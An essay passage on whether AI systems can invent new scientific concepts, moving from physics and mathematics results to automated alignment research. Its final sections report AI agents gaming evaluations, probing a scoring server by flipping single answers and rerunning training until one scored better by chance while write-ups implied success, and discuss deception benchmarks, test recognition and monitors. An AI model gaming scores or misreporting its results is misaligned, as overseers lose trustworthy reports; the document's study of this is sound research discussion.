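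Suppose a clock moves at 0.6 times the speed of light. After 10 seconds it is 6 light-seconds away, and the formula gives *t*′ = (10 − 3.6)/0.8 = 8 seconds. Henri Poincaré called such a quantity "fictitious time". Einstein held that it was simply time, and that the moving clock would show 8 seconds.

Lorentz's equations are the same as Einstein's, which creates a difficulty for the Einstein Test. A model could copy them from its training text without having Einstein's new concept of time. The testers would have to check what the model takes the symbols to mean, for example by asking whether two clocks will disagree when they meet again.

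The same applies to gravity. Other physicists, including Gunnar Nordström and Max Abraham, were trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity before 1915, and that year David Hilbert was competing with Einstein to find the equations. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a collection of text that ended in 1911 and included the German journals would already contain the jump that Zahavy thinks models cannot make. Hassabis's version would mostly test the later work of finding the right mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly do. A cutoff before 1907 would test the jump better.

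Einstein's contribution was still substantial, since other physicists had the same materials and did not reach his theory. But the test should compare a model with those physicists as well as with Einstein. A model that reached Lorentz's equations from the text available in 1890 would already have done something remarkable.

### The history of physics in reverse

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, 2026) base their doubts on AI's contributions to physics so far. Human physics went roughly from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to phenomenological laws such as Kepler's, and then to theories based on general principles, such as relativity. AI began with programs that found explicit laws, including BACON and SINDy, but its most prominent recent successes are networks such as GraphCast, which forecasts the weather very accurately without producing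 an explicit law.

They sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find AI examples of the first two and none of the third. They cite AI results in mathematics as evidence against any fundamental limit, and do not blame a lack of creativity. They think new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, but revolutionary ideas look wrong to most experts at first.

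The reversal is weaker evidence than the empty third category. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal reflects what people chose to build and concerns the most visible successes. Developers favoured accurate predictors because they were useful, which does not show that AI cannot find principles. Recent language-model agents go against the trend by returning explicit laws and sometimes mechanisms. As for the third category, people have produced few frameworks of that kind since calculus, so a few years without one from AI cannot establish a lasting limit.

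Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that adopts provisional axioms, works out their consequences, and revises the axioms when it meets a contradiction. Contradictions would guide its corrections, as prediction errors do in ordinary training. The proposal directly addresses Zahavy's point about missing data, and GPT-1900's training on contradictions was a crude attempt at something similar. Shalyt and colleagues also suggest that the historical tests could be useful even if current systems fail them. If AI systems could one day rediscover relativity from old text but still found no comparable theory in present-day physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

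## Machine results that were new to science and mathematics

The main doubt about a machine's rediscovery of a known result is that the answer may have leaked from the training text or from the designers. This cannot have happened if nobody knew the result before the machine found it. It may still be unclear who deserves the credit, because people may have chosen the variables, fixed the form of the answer or supplied the idea that made sense of it.

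### A formula for dark matter

Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and galaxies form inside them. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tried to predict how dense the dark matter around a halo is from the positions, velocities and masses of the halos near it. They trained a graph network, the kind of network that Lemos and colleagues later applied to the solar system, on simulated halos. A penalty made the network use as few numbers as possible for the influence of one halo on another. Symbolic regression then looked for formulas that reproduced those numbers, and returned

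*δ* = *C*₁ + *e* / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*), where *e* = Σ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*ⱼ)^*C*₇).

Here *δ* is the excess density, *M* is the halo's own mass, *M*ⱼ and *r*ⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the *C*s are fitted constants. The quantity *e* is a weighted total in which heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. The researchers' own simple formula added up the masses within a fixed distance. Its average error was 0.121, compared with 0.088 for the new formula.

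They also trained both the network and the formula without the densest halos, then tested them on those halos.

| | Error on halos like those in training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network it came from, but it fitted new cases much better. The quantity *e* is a useful defined quantity. People chose its variables and decided that each neighbour contributes separately, and the machine found how to weight mass and distance. The simulation used ordinary gravity, so the formula summarises a consequence of known physics, and interpreting it required no new idea.

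### Forces that break Newton's third law

In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Nemenman, Burton and colleagues at Emory University applied machine learning to experimental data from a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. They tracked the particles in three dimensions and trained a network to model their accelerations. The researchers split the model into three parts in advance: drag from the gas, forces from the surroundings, and a force from each of the other particles.

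Lemos and colleagues had required any two bodies to exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The Emory group left out this requirement because ions streaming past an upper particle leave a positively charged wake beneath it. The wake attracts the particle below, while the lower particle still repels the upper one. Total momentum is conserved because the gas and ions carry the difference. Physicists already knew such forces could occur, but the network measured them precisely, explaining more than 99% of the variation in the accelerations.

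The new physics came from comparing the inferred forces with standard theory. The forces contradicted two things physicists had commonly assumed: that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius, and that the distance over which its force fades does not depend on its size. The researchers could trust the result partly because they had inferred each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the values agreed.

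The network's results therefore corrected two accepted beliefs about a real system, which few of the programs described so far have done. The network used quantities that physicists already had, namely mass, charge and the fading distance. Researchers had given each particle its own properties and allowed the forces to be unequal. If they had built in Newton's third law, as seems natural, the network could not have given the right answer. Researchers also recognised which theoretical assumptions the results contradicted.

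### Adam and the missing genes

Adam was a laboratory robot that studied yeast. King, who led the project, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. Biochemists knew that yeast cells carry out certain reactions, but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam tried to identify those genes.

For each enzyme, Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled the genes for that enzyme in other organisms. It then grew yeast strains that lacked one of these candidate genes, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. It used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis and choose the next experiment. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues reported 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence.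 Adam identified three genes for an enzyme involved in making the amino acid lysine. People then purified the proteins these genes encode and confirmed by hand that they carry out the reaction.

Adam's results needed almost no human interpretation, because its designers had already defined the terms it used. Every hypothesis had the form "gene G encodes enzyme E". With about 6,000 yeast genes and 13 enzymes, there were about 78,000 possible hypotheses, all of which a person could have listed before the robot was switched on. The findings were new and true, and Adam chose good experiments to reach them, but it could propose only links between known genes and known enzymes.

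### An odd design and the idea behind it

A machine can also lead a physicist to a new concept that the machine itself does not represent. *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2016) described MELVIN, a program that designs experiments with light. The researchers gave it a target quantum state and a toolbox of lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts. MELVIN assembled parts at random, calculated the state each arrangement would produce, and kept useful arrangements as parts for later designs.

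One design produced a state that Krenn thought the available parts could not produce. The explanation lay in two crystals, each of which can turn a laser photon into a pair of photons. MELVIN had lined them up so that a pair from either crystal would leave along the same two paths. Suppose the photons from the first crystal have their polarisation rotated on the way, so that they arrive as (1, 1), while those from the second arrive as (0, 0). If only one pair arrives, there is no way to tell which crystal produced it, so the pair is in a combination of both possibilities, (0, 0) + (1, 1). The two photons are then entangled, so measuring one reveals the result for the other.

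Krenn and colleagues called this technique "entanglement by path identity" and extended it to more photons and more states. Physicists had overlapped photon paths in this way in the early 1990s, but the general technique for creating entanglement was new. People developed it by studying a surprising answer until they understood it.

They then drew each photon path as a point and each crystal as a line between two points. This turned questions about quantum experiments into questions about graphs, which mathematicians had long studied. Krenn's later program Theseus searches directly among graphs instead of assembling optical parts. The earlier machine's design had led people to the graph representation, which they then used to give Theseus a better hypothesis space.

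### Physics in 2026

The 2026 AI result in physics with the clearest record of who did what concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a particle interaction from a number called its amplitude. According to a standard argument, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero when all but one of the gluons spin the same way relative to their motion. Four physicists found an exception for certain alignments of the gluons' momenta. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions.

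OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 then simplified the expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula, and the physicists verified it. The alignments exist only for complex-valued momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no particle collider could observe the interaction directly. GPT-5.2 found a pattern that experts had missed, but the experts had chosen the problem, the exception that made it interesting, and the variables that GPT-5.2 used in its formula.

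Other results from the year may prove more useful or have been harder to obtain. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours. Anthropic's models surprised specialists by completing a notoriously long calculation in quantum field theory. A commentary on Planet Musings, a collection of physics blogs, called the calculation a significant accomplishment but said it was in a sense a mathematics problem and gave no fundamental new insight into physics. These systems worked out consequences of equations that physicists already had, which can be extremely difficult but does not require a new physical quantity.

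### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

The most direct evidence that a machine can have a useful concept unknown to people comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any person, so its network must evaluate positions in ways that people do not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of those ways and teach them to people.

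AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of internal numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists, or in other words a weighted sum of the numbers. They found and tested concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's search strongly preferred one continuation to another, and looked for a weighted sum that was reliably higher along the preferred one.
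2. They showed positions with a high value of this sum to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. If training on them did not improve its choices in other positions of the same kind, they discarded the concept. Most candidates failed.
3. They checked whether the concept fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between strong human players. This removed concepts that people probably had already.
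4. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters.

The grandmasters first attempted some of the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for others, and finally attempted a new set based on the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the final set than of the first, though some improved much more than others. The final positions were new to them, so they could not have succeeded by remembering moves.

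The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning that the puzzles rewarded strange-looking moves. The second step is stronger evidence that the concepts carry over to new positions, since the researchers could repeat it many times with networks that had not learned this about the puzzles.

Researchers usually interpret a latent variable by matching it with a known quantity, which fails if the variable is new, as it did with the double pendulum. Teaching the concepts through examples avoids that problem, because nobody has to put them into words. It also separates having a concept from explaining it. AlphaZero only had to play well, and the researchers needed a further procedure to make what it had learned available to others. A similar procedure might partly close the gap between prediction and insight on EurekaBench.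 The work is easier in chess, though, because AlphaZero could test its judgements in millions of complete games with an undisputed result, while a theory about ice shelves can't be tested as quickly or conclusively.

### A summer and autumn of proofs

A new definition in mathematics is the counterpart of a new variable in science. Around 1830, Évariste Galois explained why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. He did this by attaching to each equation a group, which is a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions. Groups turned out to be useful throughout mathematics and physics. But a proof can also succeed by combining existing definitions.

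Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a result of 20 May as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The problem is how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit in 1946, and an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". People substantially improved the result within weeks, so they understood the method well enough to use it.

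On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that later in the month the company's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic puzzles. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

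Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples, and the other 294 were general results. These figures do not support the idea that machines do well mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can require more patience than insight. However, the count does not measure how original the proofs are, and a counterexample can itself require a clever construction, as the one for Erdős's problem did.

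### Known tools and new definitions

The best-studied proof from October clearly combines known tools. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by not much more than √*x*. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error to a fixed power of *x* smaller than *x* itself. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof did not require new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

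Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a similar case from Roman Sauer. A favourite technique of Sauer's replaces a curved space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. The technique and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative", and mathematicians highly value the discovery that a tool works in an unexpected place.

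New definitions that other mathematicians have adopted are harder to find. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Brown has no obvious reason to play the model down, which makes his statement somewhat more credible. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects people to do new things with the "clever new ideas" in the papers once they understand them. The two views are compatible, since a proof can contain a new idea without founding a theory.

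The nearest candidate for a new concept is in the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November after working with Claude. In August, according to TechSpot, an unreleased version of Claude had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, as the hypothesis predicts for all of them. The previous best lower bound was 41.6%.

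The full proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point, and the number of times is called the multiplicity. For example, *x*³ has a zero of multiplicity three at *x* = 0, because its first and second derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so they have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Claude's contribution was to imitate multiplicity with theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as one more zero at the same point, and Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

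Alpöge had chosen the general direction and found a setting where the ingredients might combine. The lifts and Stepanov's method were already known. Replacing multiplicity with a chain that grows with the problem appears to be new, and it fills a gap that mathematicians had recognised for decades. This substitute could become a concept in its own right if others can define it cleanly and use it elsewhere.

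Mathematicians cannot yet easily understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof within a day, but that Alpöge released no readable paper alongside it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

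De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that this one therefore hardly counts. That standard seems too strict for proof, since the code establishes that the theorem is true, but insight matters a great deal for judging concepts. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to put more effort into finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". If someone finds a short version of the Riemann proof, it will show which of Claude's steps were essential.

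Lean could also help to identify new concepts, because a proof in Lean has to include explicit definitions. Researchers could give definitions from the Riemann proof to a prover working on unrelated problems and measure how much shorter its proofs become. Most of the definitions would probably not shorten any proof but the one they came from. A definition that shortened many other proofs would have passed the same test as mass, and researchers could find it without understanding the original 17 million lines.

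Such a test would still begin with problems that people had posed. Nicholas Williams points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Every problem on OpenAI's October list was already stated precisely in existing terms, so the success rate could not show whether the model would have thought of the problems itself.

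## What the evidence implies for automating alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out whether the systems do. The mathematics problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were already fully stated, but many alignment problems are not yet, because researchers lack agreed definitions of the things they most want to control, such as a model's goals.

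### Two kinds of alignment work

Some alignment work starts with a measurable target. A researcher might want a model to comply with fewer harmful requests, or a detector to catch more of them, and can measure whether an idea helped. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) calls such problems "outcome-gradable". Other work has no such target until researchers decide what counts as deceiving someone, having a goal, or faithfully explaining what a network computes.

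A task that looks like the first kind of work can also require the second. Suppose a benchmark asks a model 100 factual questions twice, once plainly and once with pressure to say something false. The number of answers that change is a defined quantity that anyone can compute. Calling it a measure of deception assumes that the model believes its plain answers. Belief is a posited quantity, and it is useful only if it also predicts what the model does elsewhere. If training cuts the number of changed answers from 40 to 4, the same drop could occur because the model became more honest, learned to give the same false answer both times, or learned to recognise the test.

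The scale from the start of this report can be applied to alignment as follows.

| What the researcher adds | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|
| Constants | Better settings for a known training method |
| A formula in given variables | A detector built from a model's recorded activity and labelled examples |
| A defined quantity | The number of answers that change under pressure |
| A posited quantity | Beliefs or goals that account for a model's behaviour in many settings |
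| A change of language | Something to replace "belief" and "goal", if they turn out not to suit neural networks |

An agent that is optimizing a score can work on the first three rows. It can even try thousands of defined quantities and keep those that improve the score. But it can't determine from the score whether a quantity should be called "deception".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between empirical alignment research, which can learn from experiments, and conceptual alignment research, which depends more on argument and is therefore harder to check. The two distinctions don't quite match, because researchers run many experiments on neural networks and still disagree about what the parts of a network are.

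### Choosing the parts of a neural network

A language model contains layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use as input.

Neurons are the obvious variables for describing a network. They are also less arbitrary than an autoencoder's latent variables, which can be mixed without changing any prediction. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons would change what it computes. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for pictures of cars seen from the front and also for the faces of cats.

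The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way:

| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect A by reading the first neuron and treating negative values as zero. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the first neuron's value is 0.5, and A looks only half present. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, so anyone who studied them one at a time would get confusing results.

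Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the original network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input. In the example, it could replace the two confusing neurons with three clear features. Features are therefore posited quantities, and for several years much of the field studied them instead of neurons.

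In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the discoverers thought the network stored it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The original image model also had ordinary design problems. When Cammarata trained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

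Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only "iy" and "do it yourself", without having watched the neuron grow, would call them unrelated.

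In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) change the definition in a different way. They consider what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. It would seem to represent two unrelated concepts if we considered only its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name John to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

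Both sides can agree on nearly every activation in these examples and still disagree about which variables make the network simplest to describe, much as one could describe the rocket videos in straight or warped coordinates. Neurons also already had some support before October. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

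In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Research agents also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects.

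Replies came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single token might therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but little in the neurons. If that is right, researchers will need different variables to describe the two parts of the network.

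A harder test is whether neurons are useful for anything besides describing neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) measures Goodfire's results against the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone has seen it. The fellows' *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* gives the most useful evidence here. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. These results are respectable for variables that need no training. They also come closer to the standard that mass meets, because the same quantities proved useful for several unrelated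 tasks.

### When the score favours the wrong mechanism

Even if researchers settled on the parts, they would still have to decide which of them work together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, first treated this as a detail to formalise later but came to see it as the main source of confusion.

Researchers usually call such a group a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that they propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To score a circuit, they replace the signals from outside it, for example with signals recorded on a different prompt, and measure how closely the output still matches that of the intact model. This measure is called faithfulness, and automated methods search for circuits that score well on it.

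Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a flaw in the measure. Replacing the outside signals also changes what the components inside the circuit receive, so a circuit can score well by coping with unusual inputs. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. In a separate test on circuits they had edited, they replaced the outside signals with zeros, and on one task the ranking was wrong in 53.4% of pairs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent errors.

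A better search would not solve this problem, because it could find the better circuit and then discard it. Geng and colleagues' standard is also a proxy. It checks whether a circuit gives the same answers as the model, again with signals from outside the circuit replaced, and two different mechanisms can give the same answers. MechBench's designers could grade mechanisms because they had built them, but nobody knows the correct mechanism for a trained language model.

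The episode suggests that an automated researcher would not have returned to neurons. Developers of sparse autoencoders had clear numbers to improve, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features. An agent told to improve those numbers would probably have built better autoencoders, and would have had no reason in the scores to reconsider neurons. People changed the question after they had looked at neurons for months and doubted an example that the field had accepted for years. Agents then did much of the work, including writing the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested.

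### Agents that raise a score

Where a score exists, agents are already doing well. Wen and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

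where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing results and code. They proposed methods, trained small models and submitted predictions to a server that returned their scores. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

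Some of the successful methods use newly defined quantities. One agent scored each training example by combining four signals, including whether similar examples had the same label and whether the teacher was moderately unsure, then trained on the highest-scoring half. This method recovered 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues describe the idea as alien, though every part of it is familiar.

The 0.97 should be read with some caution, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and learn about the test from their scores. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct label. Results on new problems are better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding problems, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on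 code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but notes that benchmarks already exist for many common failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten of these, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and the invention of facts. For each one, the procedure was as follows:

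1. Four agents surveyed earlier methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if general abilities had clearly fallen.
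5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method's score is the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieves 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent cannot score well if it neglects one benchmark. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), with 82% for deception. In all ten cases the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

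Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison says more about the value of rapid trial and error than about the quality of a first idea. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores. (Wen and colleagues' agents did improve more when each began with a different research direction.)

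Little in these results required a new concept. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from one earlier paper, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same established family of techniques. The benchmarks already defined flattery and power-seeking. The first risk Chen and colleagues list for automated alignment is failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark, because the agents would have nothing to improve.

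The same study includes an early test on a model of commercial quality. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. The agent was working to improve the score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well its method works.

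### Agents that have to find an idea

Having a score to optimize is not always enough for AI agents to invent a good new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that was absent from their training data. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, and much of the method seemed to come from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

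Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups implied that they had succeeded. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even newer models failed to match the human technique, though they had probably read about it in training, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty too.

These agents had a clear metric to raise, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. The most likely reason for the different outcomes is the starting point. Chen and colleagues' agents began with small models that had plenty of room to improve, and there were many published methods for improving them. In Epoch AI's test, the baseline already included the obvious methods. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different models.

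Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the score. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question, from alignment research at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how far one can control them. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing for experiments.

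The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It chose its own traits to measure, and the human reviewer thought they looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised a similar doubt, asking how a fixed list of words could detect wordiness and not just topic. The agents responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats.

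Choosing poor variables was therefore a large part of the failure on personas, but the agents also used too little data and wrote badly. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The pattern fits EurekaBench, where the best agents came much closer to people in predictive accuracy than in insight.

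Companies' own figures suggest that AI systems already do a good deal of research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is steep, although Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and it does not measure how much of the work required a new concept. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, write that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

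### Is checking easier than producing?

One argument for optimism is that people do not have to produce alignment research if they can check it. Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, has long defended this view, and the experiments give it some support. Wen and colleagues write that they needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. The researchers who graded Kirgis and colleagues' papers spent days judging answers to questions that had taken them months to answer themselves.

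A wrong concept can pass every available check. Changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity gave the right rotation for Mercury's orbit, and that calculation was easy to check. But it took another theory to show that gravity was not a force with a slightly different exponent. Similarly, in interpretability, the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can look much like those from a trained network on the usual overall scores.

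"Checking" here means confirming both that a method really raised the score and that the score measures what it is supposed to measure. People can easily do the first check by rerunning the method on new data. In the experiments where agents succeeded, people had done the second check beforehand. Wen and colleagues likewise predict that the bottleneck will move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They also expect that agents trained only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

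Chen and colleagues found that agents produced methods that generalised when they worked on several benchmarks, but not when they worked on one. Several benchmarks provide a check, much as physicists can check a mass by confirming that collisions and a scale give the same value. But benchmarks that share an assumption can all be wrong together. If every test of deception treats the model's plain answer as its belief, agreement among the tests is no evidence that the answer is its belief.

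AI reviewers might take over some of the second job, since they noticed many of the flaws in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied. It is unclear how much this proves, because both papers were bad and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. A better test would include good papers, especially ones that rest on an unfamiliar concept.

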